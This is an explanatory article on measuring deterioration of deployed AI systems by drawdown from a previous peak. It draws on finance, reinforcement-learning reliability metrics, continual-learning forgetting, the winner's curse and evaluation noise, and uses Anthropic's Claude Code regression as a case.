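# Measuring the deterioration of a deployed AI system by its worst decline from a previous peak

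## What is a decline from a previous peak, and on what series is it measured?

A drawdown is the amount by which a quantity is below the highest value it has reached. The term comes from finance, where managers track how far an account has fallen from its peak, and AI researchers now apply it to performance scores. Organisations that deploy an AI system usually score it at regular intervals, for instance by the share of a fixed set of tasks it completes each day. The score fluctuates and is below its earlier peak on most days, so at some point someone has to judge whether the system has got worse.

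It can be hard to tell whether a system has deteriorated, even when it has. In March 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become less capable, and they were right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that the company made between 4 March and 16 April, the last of which it reversed on 20 April. But at first the company's staff could not easily tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problem. An evaluator can just as easily make the opposite mistake and roll back a system that has nothing wrong with it because it scored well below its previous best.

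Three terms help distinguish the two situations. A *policy* is the fixed rule by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. In a deployed language model, the policy depends on settings and instructions as well as the trained model, so Anthropic changed the policy both by lowering the default amount of reasoning and by adding a line to the model's standing instructions. A *reward* is the number that a scorer assigns to what the system did, such as 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one. *Expected performance* is the average reward the system would earn over an unlimited number of trials, which nobody can observe. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) likewise treat the true performance of systems that learn by trial and reward as a statistic over infinitely many runs, and estimate it from a finite batch.

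A *sound system* is one whose expected performance has not fallen, even if its latest scores are low. *Deterioration* is a lasting fall in expected performance. To judge whether a system has deteriorated, evaluators need a *reference period*, a stretch of operation that they accept as healthy and use to estimate how much the scores normally vary.

### The definitions, and ten days of scores

Write X(t) for the value of the series at time t. The running peak M(t) is the largest value of X up to and including time t. The drawdown is

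D(t) = M(t) − X(t),

which is zero whenever the series stands at its high and positive otherwise. The maximum drawdown of a record is the largest value that D(t) takes anywhere in it. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014), in *Drawdown*, give the same definitions for a path in continuous time. The percentage form divides the drawdown by the running peak, D(t)/M(t). The length of a decline is the time since the series last stood at its running peak.

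Suppose a system passes the following percentages of its daily tests.

| Day | Score X | Running peak M | Drawdown D | Days since peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 74 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 78 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | 78 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 69 | 78 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 71 | 78 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 76 | 78 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 73 | 78 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 77 | 78 | 1 | 6 |

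The system ends 7 points above where it started. Its maximum drawdown is 9 points, from 78 on day 4 to 69 on day 6, or 11.5% of the peak. Its present drawdown is 1 point, and the present decline is six days long. (So depth and length can disagree: the decline is at its longest on day 10, when it is also nearly over.)

Unlike an average or a standard deviation, a drawdown depends on the order of the scores. If the same ten scores were sorted from lowest to highest, the maximum drawdown would be zero, while the mean would still be 73.5. Drawdown also depends on how often the system is tested. An evaluator who had tested only on the odd days would have recorded 70, 72, 75, 71, 73 and found a maximum drawdown of 4 points. Goldberg and Mahmoud note the same effect in markets, where daily prices do not show a crash that reverses within the day. Chan and colleagues use drawdown as one of several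 measures of reliability. They warn that it is the only one biased by evaluation frequency, and advise comparing systems on it only when they were evaluated equally often.

### Where the measure comes from

Fund managers watch drawdowns because their clients do. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2003) write in *Portfolio Optimization with Drawdown Constraints* that a client rarely stays with a manager whose account has been below its peak for more than two years, and that a bank will typically review a trader's system at a drawdown of about 15% of the capital behind it and may shut it down at about 20%. They objected that the maximum drawdown rests on a single event, and proposed averaging the worst few per cent of all the drawdowns in a record. Narrowing that share to the single worst drawdown gives the maximum drawdown, and widening it to include them all gives the average drawdown. In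 the ten-day example, the maximum is 9, the mean of the two worst days is 8, and the average over all ten days is 2.9. They developed the idea further in *Drawdown measure in portfolio optimization* (2005), which Chan and colleagues cite as their source for the measure. Goldberg and Mahmoud trace the mathematics back to a 1975 analysis of Brownian motion, the standard model of a path that moves by many small independent random steps.

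### The present fall and the worst fall

On day 10 the example has a present drawdown of 1, from the last row of the table, and a maximum drawdown of 9, from the row for day 6. The two are easy to confuse, but the present drawdown can shrink back to zero, while the maximum can only stay the same or grow as the record gets longer. A depth that would be alarming as a present drawdown may therefore be ordinary as a maximum drawdown.

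In trading, for example, a strategy's quality is usually expressed as its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly profit divided by the yearly standard deviation of profit. *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2017) analyses the present drawdown, meaning how far a strategy now stands below its previous peak, when accumulated profit follows a Brownian motion with a steady upward drift. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and ten years of trading, the chance that the present drawdown exceeds 1.5 yearly standard deviations is 5%. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) simulates the same kind of strategy but records the worst fall over the whole period. The median worst fall was 0.77 yearly standard deviations after one year and 1.37 after five. The chance that a five-year record contains a fall of roughly 1.5 yearly standard deviations or more is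 therefore close to 50%, even though the chance of seeing one at a given moment is about 5%. An evaluator who takes the worst fall in a long record and looks up its probability in a table made for present drawdowns will therefore raise false alarms, meaning alarms while the system is sound, far more often than the table indicates.

The length of a decline can also be measured in different ways. Rej and colleagues measure the present decline, from the last peak to now, while Landolfi measures the longest gap between two successive record highs. In the ten-day example, the longest completed gap is two days, from day 2 to day 4, but the series has now been below its peak for six days. Counting only completed gaps leaves out the current decline, which is the one the evaluator is worried about.

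### Two kinds of series

So far X(t) could be anything. In practice evaluators apply the formula to two quite different things, and it means something different on each.

A *score series* records the performance measured in each period, such as the daily pass rate above. When the system is working properly and its tasks stay the same, the scores vary around a constant level, and chance variation in one period does not affect the score in the next.

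A *cumulative surplus* is a running total. Choose a fixed reference value k, subtract it from each period's reward, and add up the differences:

S(t) = (r₁ − k) + (r₂ − k) + … + (rₜ − k), starting from S(0) = 0.

If k is somewhat below what the system scored in the reference period, the running total rises as long as the system is sound. The total is then comparable to a trader's accumulated profit, which is the kind of series that Rej and colleagues and Landolfi model. With k = 72, the ten scores give running totals of −2, 0, 0, 6, 9, 6, 5, 9, 10 and 15. The maximum drawdown is now 4, on day 7 instead of day 6, and the present drawdown is zero because the series ends at a new high.

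A system with an expected score of 74 and a reference value of 72 gains an average of 2 points of surplus a day. If it permanently deteriorates to an expected score of 70, the score series drops by about 4 points and stays there, so the typical drawdown is not much larger after a hundred days than after ten. The cumulative surplus, however, starts losing an average of 2 points a day, so its drawdown keeps growing while the deterioration lasts, reaching about 20 points after ten days and about 200 after a hundred.

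If the healthy system scores 50 on a single day, for example because of a server fault, the score series shows a large drawdown that disappears the next day. The surplus falls by 22 points and takes about eleven ordinary days to recover.

How much the time since the last peak reveals also depends on the series. If daily scores are independent and have no trend, then, ignoring ties, the chance that day n sets a new record is 1/n. A sound system therefore has only a 1% chance of setting a record on its hundredth day, so a long wait since the last peak is evidence of almost nothing. A sound system's cumulative surplus, by contrast, keeps reaching new highs, so a long wait for one is evidence of deterioration. The probabilities Rej and colleagues calculated therefore do not apply to a daily pass rate, because their model requires a series that trends upward and whose total includes all past luck.

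The surplus has its own weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of k. With k = 75, the surplus for the same ten scores ends at −15 and has a maximum drawdown of 17, even though the system is the same. If k is above the expected performance of a sound system, the surplus keeps falling and the drawdown grows without limit. If k is far below it, the drawdown misses a modest deterioration. For example, if the system above slipped from 74 to 73, its surplus would still rise, but half as fast.

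Either series can also be too coarse. Anthropic's three changes each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. One of the faults struck only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. If such sessions were a tenth of all use and lost 20 points, the overall score would fall by 2, which is easy to take for noise. (These two numbers are illustrative; Anthropic's post gives neither.)

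### Why percentages mislead

Chekhlov and colleagues explain the percentage form with an account that falls from $10 million to $9 million, a drawdown of 10%. The percentage is meaningful because an account at zero has no money left. Most reward scales have no such zero. The designer of a scoring rule could have added 100 to every score without changing which behaviour the rule favours, but the same decline would then be a different percentage of the peak.

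The worst fall in the ten-day example is from 78 to 69. Adding 100 to every score makes it a fall from 178 to 169, or 5.1%. Subtracting 60, perhaps to report the margin over a simpler system that scores 60, makes it a fall from 18 to 9, or 50%. Subtracting 70 makes it a fall from 8 to -1, or 112.5%. The drawdown is 9 points in every case. Goldberg and Mahmoud prove that this holds in general, because adding a constant to the whole path raises the running peak by the same constant, which cancels when the score is subtracted from the peak. When every reward is negative, for instance when a system is penalized for each step it takes, the percentage form has the wrong sign.

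Pass rates have a natural zero, so a percentage change is well defined, but its size depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If a pass rate falls from 78% to 69%, it has dropped by 11.5% of its earlier value, while the failure rate has risen from 22% to 31%, an increase of 41%.

The percentage works even worse on a cumulative surplus, because the total starts at zero and the formula divides by the running peak. The proof about constants covers only a constant added once to the whole path. Adding a constant to every period's reward changes the slope of the running total, and so also changes the drawdown in points, unless the evaluator raises k by the same amount.

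A drawdown measured in points has the reverse defect, because it depends on the unit. Multiplying every score by ten makes the drawdown ten times as large. Dividing the drawdown by a measure of spread removes both problems, since adding a constant to every score changes neither quantity and changing the unit scales both equally. Rej and colleagues divide by the yearly standard deviation of profit, while Chan and colleagues divide by a range of performance, from the starting score to the 95th percentile. For a deployed system, the natural divisor is the standard deviation of the scores in the reference period, because the result also shows how the fall compares with ordinary variation.

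### What a start-to-end comparison leaves out

Comparing only the first and last scores in the ten-day example shows a gain of 7 points but misses the dip in between. The dip matters only if something happened during it that the recovery did not undo, as is often the case in finance. Goldberg and Mahmoud describe an investor who trades with borrowed money. After a steep fall, the lenders withdraw and the investor has to sell at the bottom, so he does not benefit when the market recovers.

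Users of an AI system are in a similar position, because they use it on particular days. At least one of Anthropic's three changes was in force on nearly every day from 4 March to 20 April, but a comparison of 3 March with 21 April would show no loss from any of them. It might well show a gain, since the company released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April. The depth of the decline is unclear because Anthropic published dates and causes but no daily scores. The only figure in its account is a 3% drop in a single evaluation, which it attributes to the added line of instructions. Some of the damage outlasted the repair. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions over the tool's performance.

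## How have AI researchers used declines from a peak?

Much of the AI research on declines from a peak concerns systems that are still learning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, every update changes the policy slightly. Researchers score the policy at regular intervals during training and plot the scores as a learning curve. The curve should rise, but it often drops along the way, and a training run that ends well may have included a long period of poor performance.

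### Averaging the worst drawdowns

Chan and colleagues wanted to measure how reliable learning algorithms are, as distinct from how well they score. They looked at variation over time within one training run, between separate runs of the same algorithm, and between rollouts of a finished policy (a rollout is one trial of the policy on its task). In each case they measured both the ordinary spread and the worst tail. For the spread they used the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the tail they used conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

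CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ q_α ],

where q_α is the α-quantile of X, the value below which a share α of the outcomes lies. In words, it is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 5% and 1,000 rollouts, it is the average score of the worst 50. The 5th percentile alone would show where the bad tail begins but not how bad it gets, and the single worst rollout might be a freak.

Applied to the drawdowns of a learning curve, this gives what Chan and colleagues call "long-term risk across time". It is the same average of the worst drawdowns that Chekhlov and colleagues proposed for investment accounts. (Chan and colleagues subtract the peak from the score, so their drawdowns are negative and the worst ones are the lowest.)

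Their "short-term risk across time" is the same kind of average, but over the changes from one evaluation to the next. The two worst daily changes in the ten-day example are falls of 6 and 3 points, which average 4.5. The two measures differ most when a score declines slowly. If it loses one point a day for nine days, no daily change is larger than one point, but the drawdown reaches 9 points.

Chan and colleagues say that the evaluation-frequency bias in drawdown does not affect the short-term measure, because they divide each change by the time between evaluations. This seems to be true only when the decline is steady. Chance variation around a constant level produces changes about as large over two days as over one, so dividing by two roughly halves the measured rate. In the ten-day example, the worst change between daily tests is 6 points. An evaluator who tested only on the odd days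 would find a worst change of 4 points in two days, or 2 points a day.

### High scores and reliability

Chan and colleagues tested their measures on two groups of algorithms. The first group had five algorithms that control the continuous movements of simulated robots, such as walkers and swimmers. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task, for two million steps each time, and scored it every 1,000 steps. They then ran the last saved policy from each training run, unchanged, for 30 rollouts. The second group had four variants of DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learns to play Atari video games. For these they used existing training records, which covered 60 games, with five runs per game and a score for every million frames. Because rewards differ in scale from task to task, they ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks.

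The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Among the robot-control algorithms, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, including drawdown, but both were relatively unreliable after training. Among the Atari algorithms, Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though not always by a significant margin. The SAC result is probably more useful to anyone deploying a system, because SAC's steadier learning curve did not mean that the finished policy was steady. However, Chan and colleagues had tuned the robot-control algorithms for final performance, and different settings might have produced different reliability.

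Two more recent papers also find large differences in stability. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), a single spike in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, permanently ruined a training run of PPO, another of the five robot-control algorithms. SAC and TD3 had earned comparable rewards before the spike and stayed stable after it. The paper reports that high-scoring language models are often similarly fragile during training. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO's total reward on one simulated standing task ranged from 200 to 900. The newer method TD-MPC varied very little on the same task. Even TD-MPC had a typical variation of around 10% at best, twice the level the paper describes as reasonable for practical use.

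### Forgetting as a fall from the best past score

Researchers in continual learning study systems that learn one task after another, and that may lose earlier abilities in the process. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined this forgetting as a fall from a peak. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on task j after the system has trained on tasks 1 to k. The forgetting of task j is then

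f(k, j) = max over l < k of a(l, j) − a(k, j),

the best past accuracy minus the present accuracy. They average it over all earlier tasks. In their example, accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the system learns three more tasks, so forgetting is 0.3. An older measure started from the accuracy just after learning the task and would give 0.2, which leaves out the fact that the second task had first improved performance on the first.

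This measure of forgetting is almost a drawdown, except that the peak excludes the present score. If a task's score is a new best, its forgetting is negative, whereas its drawdown would be zero. Average forgetting can therefore hide losses. For example, the average over two tasks is zero if one beats its previous best by 0.2 and the other falls 0.2 below its own.

A system can avoid forgetting by hardly learning anything. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added a second measure, intransigence, which is how far the system's accuracy on the newest task falls below the accuracy of a model trained on all the data at once. Drawdown needs a similar second measure, because a system whose score stays low throughout has little drawdown.

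### What testing after every update revealed

Continual-learning researchers usually tested their systems only at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, instead tested after every training update and proposed measures of the worst performance during training.

The first is minimum accuracy. For each earlier task, it takes the lowest accuracy at any time since the system finished learning that task, and then averages over the tasks:

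min-ACC = (1/(k − 1)) × Σᵢ minₙ A(i, n),

where A(i, n) is the accuracy on task i after update n, and n runs from the end of task i to the present. This is a level, so it shows how bad things got but not how far they fell.

Their other measure, windowed forgetting, is a fall. For one task it is the largest drop from an earlier to a later score within any w consecutive evaluations:

WF(w) = max of A(m) − A(n), where m comes before n and both lie within the same w evaluations.

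If w covers the whole record, this is exactly the maximum drawdown. In the ten-day example, a window of two days gives 6 points and a window of three days gives 9, which is already the maximum. A slow slide would need a longer window, and De Lange and colleagues used both 10 and 100 evaluations. (They also report a measure called forgetting, for which they cite Chaudhry and colleagues, but they calculate it from the accuracy just after learning. Two papers can therefore report different forgetting for the same scores.)

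Their main experiments used experience replay, a method that stores some old examples and mixes them into the training on new tasks. In one experiment, the system learned to recognise handwritten digits, with two new digits in each task. In a harder one, it learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 groups. The table gives the results for different testing intervals, in percentages and percentage points.

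| Updates between tests | Digits: minimum accuracy | Digits: largest fall within 100 tests | Photographs: minimum accuracy | Photographs: largest fall within 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 21.2 | 0.5 | 64.6 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 17.2 | 1.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 60.5 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 59.3 |

An evaluator who tested the system on the digits every 100 updates would have missed most of the decline, because accuracy on the earlier digits fell sharply just after a new pair arrived and had largely recovered by the next test. De Lange and colleagues named this temporary loss the stability gap. In a variant that used a set of small colour images and showed the system each example only once, accuracy on every earlier task dropped to zero at least once, but the final average accuracy was 41.8%.

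Their explanation is that when a new task begins, the system already handles the stored examples well, so those examples produce almost no correction. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new task and damage performance on the old ones. As errors on the stored examples grow, so does the correction they produce, and the system relearns what it has just lost. De Lange and colleagues found the same gap in methods that penalise changes to important parameters, because the penalty is zero until the parameters have moved. The gap also grew when the tasks were less alike. In an experiment with rotated digits, raising the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points and the minimum accuracy by 25.1 points.

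A small test set can exaggerate the worst fall. When De Lange and colleagues scored the digit system on 100 test images per task instead of the full test set, the largest fall within 100 consecutive tests rose from 20.8 to 27.8 points, though the training was the same. With 1,000 images per task, it was 21.2 points.

*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) notes that researchers have since found the stability gap in large language models. *STABLE* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce the gap by pulling the model back towards its earlier solution whenever its parameters drift beyond a fixed limit.

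### Is the reported policy the best one visited?

If performance rises and falls during training, the last policy may not be the best. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, checked how much this matters. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, 30 times each, and estimated the expected performance of the policies along the way by running each from the same 500 starting positions. (Even with 500 trials, the policy with the highest estimate is likely to owe a little of its lead to luck.)

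They measured degradation with a scaled drawdown:

δ = (best so far − present) / (best so far − the lower of present and average so far).

The numerator is the ordinary drawdown, and the average performance so far is used only to scale it. A value of 0 means that the present policy is the best yet, and 1 means that performance has fallen back to its average so far or below. Like a drawdown divided by a standard deviation, the measure stays the same if performance is measured from a different zero or in different units.

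The measure δ suits a rising curve, whose average stays well below its recent scores. It is much less informative on a level series. In the ten-day example, δ is 1 on day 6, when the drawdown is 9 points. It is also 1 on day 9, when the drawdown is only 5 points, because that day's score of 73 is just below the average so far. In all, δ reaches 1 on four of the ten days. For a sound system whose scores vary evenly around a constant level, it would reach 1 about half the time.

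Degradation was moderate on most tasks. The median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on a two-legged walking task, and tended to be higher in more complex simulations. Echevarrieta and colleagues also divided each training run into initial, learning and convergence stages. The median was below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations of task and stage.

They then compared three ways of choosing which policy to report. The first keeps the last policy, and the second keeps the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes. The third, validation, runs separate test episodes, five at a time, and keeps the policy that does best on them. This testing takes about 20% of the resources used for training. Excluding ties, validation chose a better policy than the first method in 66% of comparisons when degradation was below 0.25, 95% when it was between 0.25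 and 0.75, and 100% when it was higher. It chose a better policy than the second method in 75%, 88% and 92% of comparisons over the same three ranges.

The reported policy is often not the best one visited, but the loss may be small. Echevarrieta and colleagues scored each choice on a scale from 0, the worst policy visited, to 1, the best. For validation, they set the top of the scale higher, at the best policy that training could have reached if it had also used the time spent on testing. The median score was at least 0.75 in 20 of the 21 combinations for each of the two faster methods, and in all 21 for validation. However, training starts from a nearly random policy, so a policy can score high because it is far better than the worst one and still fall well short of the best.

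Using the last policy or the training average takes fewer resources than validation but did worse on efficiency, which Echevarrieta and colleagues define as the share of the training time that had passed when a policy at least as good as the chosen one first appeared. Median efficiency was at least 0.75 in only 6 of the 21 combinations for the last policy, compared with 12 for the training average and 19 for validation. In the other combinations, more than a quarter of the training time in a typical run did not improve the chosen policy. This was partly because the methods chose poor policies and partly because training continued long after performance had levelled off.

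The average over training episodes did poorly partly because it mixes results from several successive policies. Its curve was smoother than the true one, so declines appeared late or only faintly. An operator who monitors a moving average across several software releases can have the same problem. Echevarrieta and colleagues expect their conclusions to depend on the amount of degradation rather than the algorithm, but they tested only PPO.

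### Language models with changing memories and versions

A language model's policy can change without any further training, for example when the system around it stores notes from past work and feeds them back to the model. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) measures forgetting in such memories. For each task, it takes the best accuracy over the next t memory updates and subtracts the accuracy after the last of them:

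F(t) = average over tasks of [best accuracy within t updates − accuracy after t updates].

In this paper, the peak can include the present score, so each task's result is a true drawdown. These drawdowns are averaged over tasks of the same age, and a gain on one task cannot cancel a loss on another. Testing every task after every update takes a lot of computation, so the paper uses only certain checkpoints, which can miss short-lived peaks and make forgetting look smaller than it is.

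A model's average score can also rise while its performance on some questions declines. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracks individual questions while language models go through further training. Even when the overall score improved, between 6.1% and 16% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly could be wrong afterwards. The paper also counts the questions that some checkpoint answered correctly during training but the final one did not. This count can overstate forgetting. If a model gets a question right half the time by chance, at least one of many checkpoints will almost certainly answer it correctly, and an unlucky final answer then looks like forgetting.

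*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that its developers improved in five rounds. Its accuracy on simulated cases rose from 93.0% to a peak of 95.3% in the third round, then fell to 94.1% by the fifth, a drawdown of 1.2 points. Between the fourth and fifth versions, simulated accuracy fell by 1.07 points, but the rate of bad cases that inspectors confirmed also fell, by 2.14 points. An operator who automatically restored the version with the best simulated accuracy would have lost any such reduction in bad cases.

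### From a learning system to a fixed one

The formulas work on any series of scores, but a fall during training means something different from a fall after the policy stops changing. Each point on a learning curve comes from a different policy, so a fall can be a real loss of expected performance, and the effect of a bad update lasts until later updates repair it. Chan and colleagues argue that learning curves therefore behave like an accumulation of shocks, which would make them more like a cumulative surplus than a daily pass rate. Their evidence is mixed. Before they removed the trend, a standard statistical test rejected this kind of accumulation in 72% of the Atari runs.

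Chan and colleagues use drawdown only during training, and judge a finished policy by the interquartile range and the conditional value at risk of its rollouts. They do this because independent rollouts have no meaningful order when the policy is fixed and its tasks stay the same. Shuffling the rollouts would change the drawdown but add no information about the policy.

During training, frequent testing can reveal real but temporary losses, such as the stability gap. But with a fixed policy, more frequent tests produce more lucky highs and unlucky lows, so the maximum drawdown tends to grow even if nothing has changed. The extra tests are still useful if the evaluator pools them to get a better estimate of the average.

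Many deployed systems stay the same until the operator releases a new version or edits the instructions. At each change, the operator can use the methods for learning systems: keep the earlier versions, run old and new versions on the same separate tests, and compare the result on each task with the best past result. Between changes, the operator needs a statistical test of whether the rewards have fallen by more than chance would explain. A system that writes to its own memory keeps changing, so its operator has to save copies of both the memory and the model to compare versions.

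## How far below its best day does an unchanged system usually score?

Suppose an operator tests a system on 50 new tasks every day. The system's true pass rate is 60% and never changes, but the daily score does, because some days bring easier tasks and because the system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, give the variance of such a score as

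p(1 − p)/N,

where p is the true pass rate and N the number of independent tasks. Here the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.0048. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.069, or 6.9 points, so about two days in three score between 53% and 67%.

The best day in the record is a lucky one, and the longer the record, the luckier it tends to be. Scores based on 50 tasks follow the normal curve closely. For n independent normal scores, Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean, by

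Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The table uses slightly more exact values.

| Days in the record | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best day, 50 tasks a day | Average day's distance below it, 50 tasks a day | The same distance, 500 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 71% | 10.7 points | 3.4 points |
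| 100 | 2.51 | 77% | 17.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82% | 22.5 points | 7.1 points |

After 100 days the best daily score is near 77%, and an ordinary day scores 17 points lower even though the system has not changed. A rule to roll the system back whenever it scored at least 10 points below its best would trigger on about five days in six in a typical 100-day record.

The same bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse, affects public rankings of language models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They estimate that the shared top score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. That is more than the 0.8 points by which a new model typically took the lead in 2025.

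If all 173 models had been equally good, and each had faced its own 500 tasks, the calculation in the table would put the overstatement at about 5 points. It is smaller because the models differ in ability and share the same tasks. The days of an unchanged system are all equally good, so any lead that one day has over the others is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) expresses this as a formula. On fresh test data, the paper puts the expected overstatement of the best of K candidates at

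(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal scores (1.54 for ten), and h² is the share of the measured variation that reflects real differences. For an unchanged system h² is zero. If half the variation between successive versions is real, about half of the best version's lead will disappear when the operator tests it again.

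A release rule can also inflate the starting score by selecting updates that scored well by chance. Suppose an update really lowers the pass rate by 2 points, the test of the change has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the operator releases the update only if it appears to be an improvement. By the paper's calculation, the measured results for such updates, when released, are about 3 points too high on average. They look like gains of 1 point, so the next unbiased test will seem to show a sudden decline.

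### Longer records and more frequent tests

The maximum drawdown is larger than the distances in the table because it combines a lucky peak with an unlucky trough. In an unchanged system with independent scores, the best day is equally likely to come before or after the worst day. If the best day comes first, the maximum drawdown is the full distance between the two, which averages 35 points over 100 days of 50 tasks each. If the worst day comes first, the maximum drawdown is usually a little smaller. The overall average is roughly 34 points after 100 days and 44 points after 1,000.

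A system with a three-year record will therefore usually look less stable than an identical system with a three-month record. Chan and colleagues list the length of the training run and the evaluation frequency among the things to hold constant. Investment analysts have the same problem with the Calmar ratio, a measure based on drawdown. *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* (2008) describes the ratio as "heavily influenced by the length of this time interval".

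More frequent testing has the same effect as a longer record. Over 30 days, a daily test produces 30 scores and an hourly test produces 720. With 50 fresh tasks per test, the average score is about 14 points below the best of 30 and about 22 points below the best of 720. (If the hourly scores tend to move together, the difference is smaller, because 720 related scores offer fewer separate chances of a lucky result.)

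Splitting the same number of daily tasks into smaller tests widens the gap further. If the operator runs five tests of ten tasks each day, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 500 scores in the 100-day record will be ten out of ten. An average test is then 40 points below the best, even though the system has not changed.

All these figures assume that scores are close to normal. If they are not, chance can raise the best score further above the mean. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives limits under which the expected best of ten independent scores from the same distribution can be as much as 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for normal scores. For 100 scores, the limit is 7.0, compared with 2.51. A daily pass rate will not come near these limits, but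 a score such as money earned per task might have rare, enormous values. A teaching page from San José State University shows that the expected maximum for one distribution with such values grows almost in proportion to the number of scores.

### Task noise and run noise

The daily variation, which the example treats as a single quantity, has two sources. *Task noise* comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, and *run noise* comes from the system giving different answers to the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise and shows that their variances add up to the total variance.

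For N tasks with R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(B + W/R)/N,

where B is the variance of the pass probability from task to task and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. With one run of each task, B + W equals p(1 − p), the quantity in the first formula. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result all five times. For the median model, B made up 74% of the total. Repeating the runs without limit would therefore narrow its error bars by only 14%, and those of the most variable model by 23%.

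These results are about error bars for performance on new problems, but the noise in a decline from a peak depends on whether the tasks change from day to day. If the operator uses the same 50 tasks every day, any luck in choosing them raises or lowers every score equally, so it cancels when the present score is subtracted from the peak, leaving only run noise. The next table applies the 74% share to the system with a 60% pass rate.

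| Daily test | Standard deviation | Average day's distance below the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fresh tasks, one run each | 6.9 points | 17.4 points |
| 50 fresh tasks, five runs each | 6.2 points | 15.5 points |
| 250 fresh tasks, one run each | 3.1 points | 7.8 points |
| The same 50 tasks, one run each | 3.5 points | 8.8 points |
| The same 50 tasks, five runs each | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |

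Repeated runs are a good use of money when the tasks are fixed but a poor one when they are fresh. With a fixed set, however, the operator learns only about those tasks. The set may be unusually easy, and the operator will never discover this by running it every day. It may also leave out the kind of work on which the system has got worse.

The 74% is specific to Zhou and colleagues' problems and settings, especially their temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words). On a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that task noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8, though the total was about the same. Keeping the tasks the same would therefore remove less of the daily variation at a higher temperature.

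Setting the temperature to zero does not remove run noise either. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Kübler and colleagues note that a model's answer can therefore depend on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing at the same time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models, each with two sets of supporting software. Even at temperature zero, a full run's score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With that much run noise, the best of 100 daily runs on all 500 tasks would be nearly 4 points above the average.

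An operator who keeps the tasks fixed but calculates the normal variation from p(1 − p)/N will overestimate it, at 6.9 points instead of 3.5 in the example, and may dismiss a real decline as chance. Results on individual questions give a more precise estimate than the standard deviation of a few daily totals. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the estimate from individual questions had about one five-hundredth of the variance of the estimate from totals. However, the estimate from individual questions assumes that nothing affects a whole day's answers at once, as an overloaded server would.

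### Avoiding a lucky peak

Adding tasks is the simplest remedy, but the gap between the peak and an average day shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Under Xu and colleagues' rule for choosing test size, the example system would need about 15,000 fresh tasks a day to reduce its average distance below the best of 100 days to 1 point.

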